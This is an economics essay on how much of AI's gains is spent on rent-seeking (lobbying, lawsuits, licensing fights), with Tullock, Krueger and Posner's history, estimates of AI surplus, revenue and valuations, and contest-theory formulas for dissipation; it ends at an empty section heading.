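# How much of the gains from AI is spent competing for rents, and how that affects the AI race

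## What a rent is, and when spending to win one is wasted

Rent-seeking is spending resources to win or keep income without adding to the total available to share. Many AI products are worth more to their users than they cost to run, and developers, chip makers, publishers, authors and investors all want a larger part of the difference. Some of what they do to get it makes the products better or cheaper. But they also pay for lobbyists, election campaigns, lawsuits and long licensing negotiations, and much of that spending only moves money from one party to another. Nobody publishes a figure for how much of the gain from AI is spent on rent-seeking, so an estimate has to begin by defining what counts as a gain and what counts as a rent-seeking cost.

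Fights over rents may also affect the AI race, in which a handful of frontier labs (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) are each trying to build the most capable models first. How fast and how carefully each lab works depends partly on what it expects of its rivals. Fights over rents could speed the race up or slow it down. If the leader can expect a large and protected income, labs have more reason to hurry, and one may cut its testing short to arrive first. But if a lab has to put money and its managers' time into lawsuits and lobbying, it has less of both for research. A law that shut out small competitors might slow development by leaving fewer companies in the race, or speed it up by leaving those companies more money to spend on development. Theory alone does not show which effect is larger.

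### Dividing the surplus of one product

Suppose an AI tool that drafts contracts has a million customers. Each pays $60 a year for it but would pay up to $100. Serving each customer takes $20 worth of labour, electricity and computing, including a share of the development cost, with each input valued at what it could earn elsewhere. The seller pays $30 because chips are scarce and the supplier can charge $10 more than the least it would have accepted. The surplus is the value of the tool to customers minus the $20 cost of providing it, which comes to $80 per customer, or $80 million a year. Customers keep $40 million of it, the seller $30 million and the chip supplier $10 million.

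*Gordon Tullock*, Econlib's encyclopedia entry on the economist, gives the standard names for these parts. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would pay minus what they do pay. Producer surplus, or economic rent, is what producers receive minus the least they would have accepted. So the seller and the chip supplier together earn $40 million in rent. Rent here means income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use, and there is nothing wrong with it in itself. Employees can earn it too. In an example from Econlib, someone on a salary of $150,000 who would stay in the job for $130,000 is earning $20,000 of rent.

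Now suppose that a group of publishers claims $20 million of the seller's income for the year, arguing that the tool learned from their documents. Each side spends $4 million on lawyers and lobbyists, and the seller ends up paying the publishers $10 million. That payment is a transfer, because it makes the seller poorer and the publishers richer by the same amount and leaves the tool's value unchanged. The $8 million in fees is a resource cost, because it paid for the time of skilled people who could have produced something else. It reduces the year's surplus from $80 million to $72 million. The dissipation ratio is the resource cost divided by the rent at stake, here 8/20, or 0.4. As a share of the whole surplus, the loss is 8/80, or a tenth. Both figures are correct, so a percentage is of little use without its denominator.

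Economists mostly use the term rent-seeking for attempts to get privileges from government. Econlib gives the example of a steel firm that spends $1 million lobbying for limits on imports, which may make sense for the firm but is a pure loss to the economy. In their survey *Rent Seeking*, Hillman and Long (2017) also apply the idea to contestable rents outside politics, such as those in university departments. This wider use fits AI better because much of the competition for rents happens in courtrooms and private negotiations.

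### From theft to import licences

In the 1950s economists began to measure what monopoly costs society, and their estimates were tiny. They counted only the purchases that a monopolist's high price prevented, and treated the extra money that the remaining customers paid as a transfer, not a loss. Tullock (2003) recalled in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* that two such estimates for the United States came to 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. In 1967 he had proposed that the transfer itself attracts spending. If a firm can gain a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to force its rivals out, it will spend the $99, and its accounts will show a profit of $1. The rest of the customers' extra money has paid for getting rid of competitors.

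Tullock compared spending to win a rent with theft. A thief who steals $100 has only moved it, but thieves use time and tools to steal and their victims buy locks, and those resources are lost whoever ends up with the $100. Hillman and Long stress that would-be thieves use their time and tools before anyone knows which of them will succeed, so the waste includes the efforts of those who get nothing.

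The term "rent-seeking" comes from Krueger's 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, which studied competition for import licences, with figures from India and Turkey. A licence let its holder buy goods at the world price and sell them at home for much more. Under one common system, officials gave out licences for industrial inputs in proportion to each firm's capacity. A firm with idle machines could then profit from building more plant, because that won it more licences, even though total imports stayed the same. Where officials had more discretion, businesses paid for trips to the capital or hired officials' relatives. Even a bribe, which looks like a pure transfer, uses up resources, because if officials do well out of bribes, people will spend years getting qualifications, or stay unemployed, while they wait for an official's job.

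Krueger's model shows how the waste could equal the whole rent. Let *w* be the farm wage, *D* the number of workers needed to distribute the permitted imports, and *I* the income from distributing them. The rent is *I* − *wD*. Because importers earn more than farmers, people leave farming to seek licences until the average income of importers and licence-seekers together falls to the farm wage. With *S* licence-seekers, that happens when *I*/(*D* + *S*) = *w*. Rearranging gives *I* − *wD* = *wS*, so the rent equals the wages that the licence-seekers could have earned on farms. For example, if 100 workers can distribute the imports and distributing them brings in 150 times the farm wage, another 50 people will leave farming to seek licences and add no output.

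Krueger estimated that rents in India in 1964 were worth 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income. For Turkey in 1968, she used a sample of imports that cost importers 1,443 million lira, including duties, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. If wholesalers' normal markup was 50 percent, the licences for these goods were worth 1,404 million lira. Scaled up to all imports, this came to about 15 percent of national product. These percentages measure the value of the rents, although people sometimes quote them as measures of waste. The waste was that large only if competition for the licences was complete, which Krueger argued was plausible but did not measure.

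*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974) starts by assuming that firms compete for a monopoly until they have together spent all it is worth. In its example, ten firms have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth $1 million. Each will spend up to $100,000 trying to get it, and together they spend the full $1 million, so the dissipation ratio is 1. Posner thought such costs had escaped notice because the winner seems to have got a bargain, while most of the money goes into failed lobbying campaigns and unsuccessful applications.

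That number greatly affects the estimated cost of monopoly. When Posner applied this reasoning to an earlier estimate, the cost rose from 0.1 percent of national product to about 3.4 percent. Posner did not trust the result, because the earlier study had used high profits to detect monopoly, and on this theory competition for the monopoly should already have used up most of those profits. The result also depends on the assumption that the people and materials needed to compete are available at a constant price. If only a few lawyers can handle a case and they charge more as a result, part of their fee is itself a rent. In the contract tool example, the true resource cost would then be somewhat below $8 million.

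Tullock later doubted that the ratio is usually near 1. According to Hillman and Long, he saw much less rent-seeking than the size of the available rents would predict. Among his reasons were that elected politicians cannot hand out favours too openly, and that many rents go to whole groups, whose members can leave the effort to each other. Most of the data needed to settle the question are missing. Hillman and Long note that outsiders can seldom observe the resources that go into a contest, and that winners tend to attribute their success to competence. A dissipation ratio of 1 is therefore best treated as an upper limit for contestants who calculate carefully, and how far below 1 the true ratio lies must be calculated separately.

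### Testing an item of spending with an equal cut

To measure how much is spent competing for rents, we first have to decide which spending counts. One workable test is to imagine that all the rivals cut an expense in the same proportion, and ask whether the total surplus would fall. If it wouldn't, the expense counts. This reasoning is familiar from arms control. *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), a blog outline of an article by the economist, describes military strength as almost wholly relative, so countries can spend heavily on weapons without changing their positions, and an agreement to hold back can leave them all better off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) makes a similar point about outcomes that states could have reached by negotiating, and adds that such agreements have been very rare. The test only sorts expenses, so it can be used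 even if the rivals would never agree to the cut.

Spending can also be partly wasted. Let *F* be the value of the resources that the cut frees and *V* the value of the useful things that go undone because of it. The wasted share of the spending that was cut is 1 − *V*/*F*, or zero if *V* is larger than *F*. In the dispute over the contract tool, halving both legal budgets frees $4 million. If the publishers still end up with $10 million and nobody else is affected, *V* is zero and the whole $4 million was waste. In Posner's account, American airlines under price regulation wasted only part of what they spent. They could not compete on fares, so they competed on service until their extra profit was gone. Passengers got better service, but it was worth less to them than it cost.

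The size of the cut matters, because the first hours of work on a case or a bill usually do more good than the last. The test covers only spending on the contest. If lobbying produces a bad law, the law's harm is a further loss and may be much larger than the lobbyists' fees.

Even truthful lobbying can be partly wasted. If ten companies each spend $1 million accurately explaining to a committee how a proposed rule on testing AI models would work in practice, and one of them could have made the same point for $1 million, the other $9 million is wasted. But if each company knows something the others don't, any cut leaves the committee worse informed. The waste can therefore be anywhere from nothing to nine tenths of the money, depending on how much the companies' information overlaps. Lobbyists also choose which facts to present, so an opponent who supplies the missing ones is useful even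 where the two seem to cancel out.

It is harder to judge how much spending on lawsuits is wasted, because a ruling can benefit people who never paid for it. Demsetz (1964) begins *The Exchange and Enforcement of Property Rights* by observing that an economy of specialists needs control over goods as well as exchange of them. If nobody knows whether training a model on a book requires the author's permission, authors and developers will find it hard to agree on a price, and a clear judgment makes that easier. If the two sides spend $10 million on the case that decides the question, halving that would save $5 million. That $5 million was wasted if the court would have reached an equally clear decision on thinner briefs, but not if thinner briefs would have led to a muddled ruling and a second lawsuit costing another $5 million. A later case on a point that courts have already settled benefits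 third parties much less. So does a case that ends in a private settlement before any ruling, although others may at least learn from the sum paid what a claim is worth.

A licence fee is a transfer, so its size adds nothing to the resource cost, which depends on what people do because of the fee. Suppose a developer pays a newspaper $10 million to use its articles, and lawyers on both sides cost $1 million. If the articles are all old and the owners keep the money, readers would lose nothing if such fees were cut, and the waste is whatever part of the $1 million in legal costs the parties could have avoided. If the newspaper instead spends $3 million of the fee on reporting it would not otherwise have done, that spending uses up resources but produces something readers and future models can use. But if fees depended on how much text a publisher owns, publishers would have a reason to produce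 filler, much as Krueger's manufacturers had a reason to build plant they did not need.

More of the spending to win a patent can be useful than wasted. Posner treated patents as a partial exception to the argument about waste, because the hope of a temporary monopoly can draw resources into invention where an ordinary market would supply too few. Patents also save inventors some of the expense of keeping secrets. But Posner also cited the economist Arnold Plant's 1934 complaint that patents draw more resources into inventing than into work that earns only a competitive return. Suppose five companies are after the same invention, which will be worth $50 million a year to society, and all of them cut their research, saving $20 million in total. If the invention then arrives six weeks later, society loses about $6 million, so about $14 million of the $20 million had gone only toward being first.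 If it arrives six months later, society loses $25 million, which is more than the cut saved, so none of the $20 million was waste.

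## Choosing which AI gains to measure against

Suppose that fights over AI rents cost $1 billion a year. That is more than 60 percent of the $1.6 billion adjusted profit that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). But it is less than a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's value when it first sold shares to the public in November, which was $1.5 trillion according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (Associated Press, 2026). Since the choice of measure can change the percentage almost a thousandfold even for one company, it helps to know what each measure of AI's gains includes and how far to trust it before adding up the costs of these fights.

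### What users gain beyond what they pay

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures are a poor measure of their value to users. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) instead used a choice experiment, asking American adults who use AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for money. Each person was offered one of seven sums between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share of people who refuse each sum traces out a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average payment users would need. In March 2026 this was $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Subscription fees don't need to be subtracted, because someone who gives up a tool also saves the fee and will take that into account when answering.

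The estimate has grown quickly. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's figure of $97 billion for 2024. That year, four large AI companies took in roughly $7 billion from generative AI in the United States. Even if all of that revenue had been profit, users would have had 93 percent of the combined total of their own gains and the companies' profit. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the most recent figure, $183 billion for July 2026. Between March and July, the number of users rose, while the average value per user fell slightly.

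These totals depend heavily on a minority of users who value access highly. Half of the users in the March survey would have given up a month's access for about $11. A total has to use the average rather than the median, but 12 percent of people refused even $500, and the calculation values their access at only that amount. If all of them would have held out for $1,000, the average would rise by about $60 and the total to about $255 billion. The figure may also be too high, because the question was hypothetical and people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

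The survey has two other limits that matter for measuring rent-seeking. It covers users' own benefits, so it misses much of what employers gain when their staff use AI. It also asks about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who needs $124 to give up all of them might need only a few dollars to give up one and switch to another. The total is a reasonable measure of what users get from AI, but a poor guide to what any one company could charge them.

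### Revenue and profit along the supply chain

Revenue figures are easier to find. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts American AI revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and over $100 billion in 2026 by some metrics. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Companies often prefer to quote annualised revenue, which projects a recent rate over a whole year. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November. Four quarters like the third would bring in only $40 billion.

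Revenue has serious faults as a measure of gains. It includes the cost of providing the service. Adding up companies' revenue can also count the same dollar several times, as when a customer pays a lab, the lab pays a cloud company and the cloud company buys chips. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. If a lab halves its prices, its revenue may fall even though its users are better off.

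Profit is closer to rent. The chip designer Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At that rate, it would earn $261 billion in a year. Its profit for the quarter was more than six times OpenAI's revenue over roughly the same three months. Part of this profit rewards past research that might have failed, but a gross margin of about 75 percent suggests that much of it is rent.

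The labs' finances look very different. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge because notes that convert into shares had risen in value. Its adjusted profit of $1.6 billion leaves out the cost of share awards to employees and some charitable gifts. Those awards are a cost to the company's owners, but if an engineer would have stayed for less, part of the award is rent, like the extra salary in Econlib's example. A lab can therefore lose money while its staff earn large rents.

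OpenAI is further from profit. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. For 2025, TechSpot gives a loss of $21 billion, while Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gives about $38.5 billion from audited accounts. The $21 billion matches OpenAI's revenue minus its $34 billion of spending, so the $38.5 billion presumably includes other charges.

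The cloud companies' gains from AI are harder to measure, because their accounts mix AI with advertising, shopping and office software. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that capital spending by the five largest will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. They are spending far more on AI than they can yet have earned from it.

That spending also makes it misleading to add up profits along the chain. Suppose a cloud company pays $40,000 for a chip that cost $10,000 to make and will last five years. The chipmaker records a $30,000 profit at once, but the cloud company spreads its cost over five years at $8,000 a year. Together they show a first-year profit of $22,000 even if nobody has used the chip. Similarly, much of Nvidia's profit comes from what its customers expect to sell later rather than what people pay for AI today. For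 now, users and chipmakers hold most of the gains, and the labs' owners mainly have the prospect of profits.

### What AI adds to GDP

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Furman made these estimates by running the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the extra investment. Furman's figures imply a GDP of about $34 trillion, so the effects are worth roughly $100 billion and $200 billion a year. Spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but most of it went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output.

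An estimate of this kind measures the effect of spending on AI, and building a data centre would raise GDP even if nobody ever used it. Furman left out any productivity gains, which he considers small and debatable so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also found only small effects on productivity. The extra demand has drawbacks too, because it arrived when the economy was already near full employment and helped push up interest rates. Private investment outside computing, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

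The estimated effect of AI on growth depends heavily on the method. A year earlier, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported another calculation by Furman, which could suggest that AI was behind almost all American growth. That calculation only removed a category of spending. The 2026 simulation allows for imports and for what the economy would have done otherwise, and the effect looks much smaller.

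Other economists are trying to measure AI output more fully. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates total American AI production, including model training, and adjusts it for quality improvements. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) counts free content as barter, in which companies supply it in exchange for the chance to advertise or market to people. Both count activity that ordinary sales figures miss, but neither measures the surplus, because the value of output includes the cost of producing it.

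### Whether the labs will keep much of the value

The labs' losses may be temporary, or selling models may never pay well. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, expect most of the value to go to the labs' suppliers and to the businesses that use the models. A company that uses a model inside its own software can change supplier by editing a setting, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the labs can charge. In the spring of 2026 the most popular Chinese one cost $1.15 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models produce), compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A lab also cannot pause to collect its profits without falling behind. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the labs to EMI, which invented the CT scanner, spent the proceeds on staying ahead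 and needed rescuing by 1980.

The suppliers are in a stronger position. In 2025, AI chips took 9 percent of the output of one of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and they are forecast to take 60 percent in 2026. Newcomers cannot quickly get the long contracts that Nvidia and the cloud companies already hold. Garicano and Saa-Requejo add that TSMC and Nvidia ration their products instead of charging as much as buyers would pay. If so, a customer with a guaranteed supply earns a rent much as Krueger's importers did, and the chip companies' profits understate the total rent that companies can compete for.

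One argument is that organisations using AI are often limited by something other than the quality of the model. A tax authority, for example, can already use AI to find suspicious returns, but it still has to justify every decision in law and deal with appeals. On this view, the organisations that manage to rearrange their work will keep much of the gain.

One reasonable objection is that a cheap model limits the price of a better one only for jobs that both can do, and a reader who replied to the essay pointed to a US government evaluation as evidence that Chinese open models were falling further behind. Labs may also learn from use, as Google did when more searches led to better results, which attracted more searches. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that this will happen widely, because corporate customers usually keep their data to themselves, but concede that it might in coding. The extreme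 case would be AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as making this the core of its business plan.

Anthropic's recent results also fit badly with the idea that competition will leave the labs with nothing. Its adjusted operating margin rose from minus 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 19 percent in the second, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it was a year earlier. OpenAI's experience is more ambiguous, since Landymore reports that the company's sales stalled after its GPT-6.2 model disappointed. This suggests that customers are not tied to one lab, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo say. But it also suggests that customers care about having a better model, which is harder to reconcile with Garicano and Saa-Requejo's third thesis.

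The disagreement is mostly about how long a lab can stay ahead and what customers will pay for its lead. One good quarter at one lab doesn't settle either question. The layers are also becoming harder to separate, because Google, Nvidia and TSMC were among the main investors in Anthropic's share sale (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*). If cheap open models do hold prices down, a law restricting them could be worth a great deal to labs that earn little today.

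### Spending now to win future rents

A company can therefore have good reason to spend more on competing for a rent than it earns in a year. For example, suppose a law would bring a lab an extra $2 billion a year for ten years, with the first payment three years from now. A profit π that arrives in year *t* is worth π/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is the return the lab could earn elsewhere. The present value of the rent, *R*, is the sum of all ten discounted payments, which is about $10.2 billion if *r* is 10 percent. If lobbying would raise the chance of the law passing from 50 to 60 percent, the lab could justify spending up to a tenth of *R* on it, or about $1 billion. Spending $800 million would therefore be sensible even if the lab were making a loss.

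The costs have to cover the same period as the rent. Suppose the lab spends $500 million a year for twelve years winning and then defending the law, and nobody spends anything to oppose it. Those payments are worth about $3.4 billion today, so if all the money goes on resources, the dissipation ratio is about a third. Dividing one year's $500 million by *R* would give 5 percent, which is far too low.

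The expected rents may never materialize. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), productivity may have to nearly triple for Big Tech's AI spending to pay off. If the law in the example turned out to be worth only $2 billion, the lab would have spent more than the law was worth, even though its decision was reasonable at the time.

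Stock market valuations are the closest thing to a public estimate of future rents, but they are unstable. In early November, Anthropic's IPO price range valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that some people had suggested weeks before (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). The company then sold its shares at a price that implied a value of $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That rise added about $250 billion to the company's value, more than American users gain from AI in a year by the Stanford estimate.

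A valuation also includes money that investors have put in. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the sale, according to Mowshowitz, and Landymore reports that the sale raised another $81 billion. Subtracting both from $1.5 trillion leaves about $1.3 trillion. At a 10 percent return, that is roughly $130 billion a year, which is fairer to compare with a year's spending. This is only a rough guide to expected rents, because some of it rewards early investors for taking a risk. It also excludes what investors expect the company to spend on lawyers and lobbyists, so the rents before those costs would be somewhat larger.

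### Matching the denominator to the question

Users' surplus is the best starting point for estimating the share of AI's gains spent competing for rents, because it measures a benefit rather than a payment. The estimate covers only the United States, so it should be compared with American costs, and a fuller total would add businesses' gains. The rent at stake is the right comparison for judging whether a company is spending sensibly. The table shows $1 billion a year as a share of each measure.

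| Denominator | Latest figure | $1 billion a year as a share | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US users' surplus | $183 billion a year (July 2026) | 0.5% | How much of the public's gain do the fights use up? |
| US AI revenue | $41 billion (2025); over $100 billion by some metrics (2026) | 2.4%; under 1% | How large are the fights compared with the industry's sales? |
| Nvidia's profit | $261 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate | 0.4% | How much could the main chip supplier afford to spend? |
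| Labs' current profit | Small or negative | Not meaningful | Can labs pay for fights without raising more money? |
| Effect of the AI boom on US GDP | About $100–200 billion a year | 0.5–1% | How do the fights compare with AI's short-term boost to the economy? |
| Anthropic's expected rents | About $130 billion a year | 0.8% | Are the company's prospects large enough to justify the spending? |
| Rent at stake in one fight | Present value, worked out case by case | Varies | What is the dissipation ratio? |

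## Calculating how much of a prize a contest uses up

Spending on a fight over a rent is usually hidden, but contest theory offers a way to estimate it from the number of rivals, what each stands to gain, and how much extra spending improves their chances. The most widely used model, from a 1980 paper by Tullock, works much like a raffle. Each rival buys tickets, nobody gets a refund, and one ticket wins the prize. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón lists lawsuits, lobbying, election campaigns and bids for contracts among the fights such models can describe.

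### Equal rivals

Suppose *n* rivals want a prize worth *R*, and rival *i* spends *x*ᵢ. That rival's chance of winning is

*p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ^*d* / (*x*₁^*d* + … + *x*ₙ^*d*)

The exponent *d* is the contest's decisiveness. If *d* is 0, everyone has the same chance of winning, whatever they spend. If *d* is 1, a rival who does a third of the spending has a third of the chance, as in a raffle. The higher *d* is, the more a small lead in spending improves the odds of winning.

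Each rival chooses the spending that makes its expected gain, *p*ᵢ*R* − *x*ᵢ, as large as possible. Let *S* be the sum on the bottom of the fraction. Spending slightly more raises the rival's chance at a rate of *d* · *x*ᵢ^(*d*−1) · (*S* − *x*ᵢ^*d*)/*S*² per dollar. An extra dollar is worth spending as long as this rate multiplied by *R* is more than 1, so each rival stops where

*R* · *d* · *x*ᵢ^(*d*−1) · (*S* − *x*ᵢ^*d*)/*S*² = 1

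This is the first-order condition. Equal rivals all end up spending the same amount *x*, so *S* is *n* · *x*^*d* and the condition shrinks to *dR*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1. Each rival therefore spends *dR*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Multiplying by *n* gives total spending, *T*:

*T* = *dR*(*n* − 1)/*n*

Dividing by *R* gives a dissipation ratio of *d*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

The seller and the publishers in the contract tool dispute were fighting over $20 million. If *d* is 1, each side spends $5 million and together they use up 50 percent of the prize. Neither side can do better by changing only its own budget. If one side spent $4 million or $6 million while the other still spent $5 million, its expected gain would fall from $5 million to about $4.9 million. Yet if both had spent $1 million, the odds would still have been even and each would have been $4 million better off. In the original example each side spent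 $4 million, which is what the formula gives when *d* is 0.8.

With five rivals and *d* at 1, each would spend only $3.2 million, because each has a smaller chance of winning. But the total would rise to $16 million, or 80 percent of the prize.

| Equal rivals | Share used up, *d* = 0.5 | Share used up, *d* = 1 | Largest *d* for which the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 1.5 |
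| 5 | 40% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 1.11 |

The last column is needed because the formula doesn't hold when *d* is too high. With two rivals and *d* at 3, the formula gives total spending of 150 percent of the prize, so each rival would expect to lose money and would do better to spend nothing. In general, a rival's expected gain is *R*/*n* − *x*, or *R*(*n* − *d*(*n* − 1))/*n*², which is negative when *d* is above *n*/(*n* − 1).

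Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (where R stands for decisiveness), worked out what two rivals should do when *d* is above 2. No fixed budget is stable, so each has to make its spending unpredictable by choosing it at random, with some amounts more likely than others. Together they spend no more than the prize on average, since either can avoid a loss by spending nothing. When *d* is 3 and the prize is divided into 80 units, they use up between 97.5 and 100 percent of it on average. So it is reasonable to assume that two equal rivals use up nearly all of the prize when *d* is well above 2.

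### Why the formula has this shape

Tullock chose his formula because it was convenient, but Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, showed that it follows from a few conditions. As Corchón sets them out, anyone who makes an effort has some chance of winning. A rival's chance rises with its own effort and falls with the efforts of others. Chances depend only on effort, not on who makes it. People who stay out don't affect anyone's chances. And the odds between any two rivals stay the same whoever else takes part. Together, these conditions mean that each rival's chance must be its own score divided by the sum of all the scores, where a score is some increasing function of effort. If the chances also stay the same when everyone doubles their effort, the score has to be *x*^*d*.

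The condition about other people taking part is the most doubtful. Corchón gives the example of a league of three teams in which the first always does better than the second when they play each other. But half the time, the third team beats the first so badly that the second wins the league, so the first two teams have equal chances of winning. If the third team drops out, the first is certain to win, although the condition implies that the odds between the first two should stay even. A fight over an AI bill could work the same way if one company's lobbying mostly hurts one particular rival.

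The condition about doubling can fail too. Hirshleifer pointed out that success might depend on the difference between two efforts rather than their ratio. In that case, spending $102 million against $101 million gives the same odds as $2 million against $1 million, which can lead to quite different results. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe attempts to find out from real data which version fits best. The leading candidates fit about equally well, and one survey concluded that telling them apart would take an unrealistic amount of data. Contestants also change their effort in response to how the contest is going, which makes the effect of effort hard to isolate. Any value of *d* for a real dispute is therefore an assumption, and it makes sense to try several.

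Economists also use the model for contests where the effort is useful. Jia and colleagues describe work showing that some patent races are mathematically equivalent to Tullock's contest, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a related function to divide profits between firms developing a dangerous technology. The formula gives only the total spent on a contest, so we still need the test of an equal cut to decide how much was wasted.

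### Unequal stakes and unequal merits

Most disputes over AI are between parties with very different amounts to win or lose. Suppose winning is worth *A* to one side and *B* to the other, and *d* is 1. The first-order conditions are then *A* · *x*_B/*T*² = 1 and *B* · *x*_A/*T*² = 1. Rearranging them gives *x*_B = *T*²/*A* and *x*_A = *T*²/*B*. Since the two amounts add up to *T*,

*T* = *AB*/(*A* + *B*)

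Two sides with stakes of 10 each would spend 5 in total. If their stakes are 10 and 1, they would spend only 0.91. The side with less to gain has little reason to spend, so the other side can win ten times out of eleven by spending 0.83. The total of 0.91 is 9 percent of the larger stake but 91 percent of the smaller one, so anyone reporting a dissipation ratio for an unequal contest has to specify which stake it uses.

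Corchón shows that the side with the larger stake prefers this fight to a coin toss when its stake is more than about 2.4 times the other's. In the example, its expected gain is about 8.3 after costs, compared with 5 from a coin toss.

When there are more than two parties, those with small stakes may not take part. At *d* = 1, a party gains from joining only if its stake is larger than the total the others are already spending. If two companies with stakes of 10 are spending 5 between them, a third with a stake of 4 will stay out. Counting everyone a law would affect can therefore greatly overstate *n*.

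One side may also have a better case or a more sympathetic judge. Let *q* be the first side's chance of winning if both spend the same amount. With equal stakes and *d* at 1, each side spends *q*(1 − *q*)*R*. If the sides are evenly matched, together they spend half the prize. If *q* is 90 percent, they spend 18 percent of it, and the first side still wins 90 percent of the time, as it would if both had spent the same token amount.

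When both the stakes and the merits are unequal, the same method gives

*T* = *q*(1 − *q*)*AB*(*A* + *B*)/(*qA* + (1 − *q*)*B*)²

Suppose a group of authors would gain $1 billion from a copyright ruling, and the lab they are suing would lose $5 billion because other authors could then bring the same claim. If each side would win half the time at equal spending, they spend about $830 million in total. If the lab would win 80 percent of the time at equal spending, the total falls to about $270 million. If the authors would win 80 percent of the time, it rises to about $1.48 billion, because their better case roughly offsets the lab's larger stake, and a close contest gives both sides a reason to spend heavily. A weak case against a defendant with more at stake may therefore waste much less than a strong one.

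### When the highest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays what they bid and the highest bidder wins for certain. Tullock's contest becomes an all-pay auction when *d* is extremely large. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) showed that equal rivals in such an auction together spend as much as the prize is worth, on average, even if there are only two.

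Neither company can settle on a predictable bid. Suppose the prize is $10 million. If one company always bid $6 million, its rival could win by bidding slightly more, and the first company would lose its $6 million without winning the prize. Each company therefore has to choose its bid at random, with every amount from zero to $10 million equally likely. A bid of $3 million then beats the rival's bid 30 percent of the time, so it wins $3 million on average, which is what it costs. The same is true of every other bid in the range, so neither company can gain by favouring one. On average, each company spends $5 million, and together they spend $10 million.

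With *n* companies competing, the chance that a given company bids *x* or less is (*x*/*R*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). Adding companies makes low bids more common, and each company's average bid falls to *R*/*n*, so the average total stays at *R*. In half of all two-company contests, however, the total will be more than the prize. A single contest in which companies spend more than the prize is therefore weak evidence that they misjudged its value.

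Hillman and Samet also considered a minimum outlay, such as the cost of preparing a serious bid. The minimum lowers total spending because some rivals stay out. With two companies and a minimum of half the prize, average spending falls to 75 percent of the prize. But a quarter of the time neither company takes part and nobody gets the prize, so the average value won is also 75 percent of the prize.

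Unequal stakes make an even bigger difference. With stakes of 10 and 1, the stronger side never needs to bid more than 1, and the weaker side stays out 90 percent of the time. Total spending averages 0.55, compared with 0.91 in the raffle version. Making a contest more decisive increases waste when the rivals are evenly matched, but can reduce it when they are not.

A long lawsuit may be closer to a war of attrition, in which the side that holds out longest wins. The winner pays only what it took to outlast its final opponent. Hillman and Samet note that equal rivals again use up the whole prize on average, but here a company can spend more than the prize is worth to it.

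### Entry, risk, budgets and free-riding

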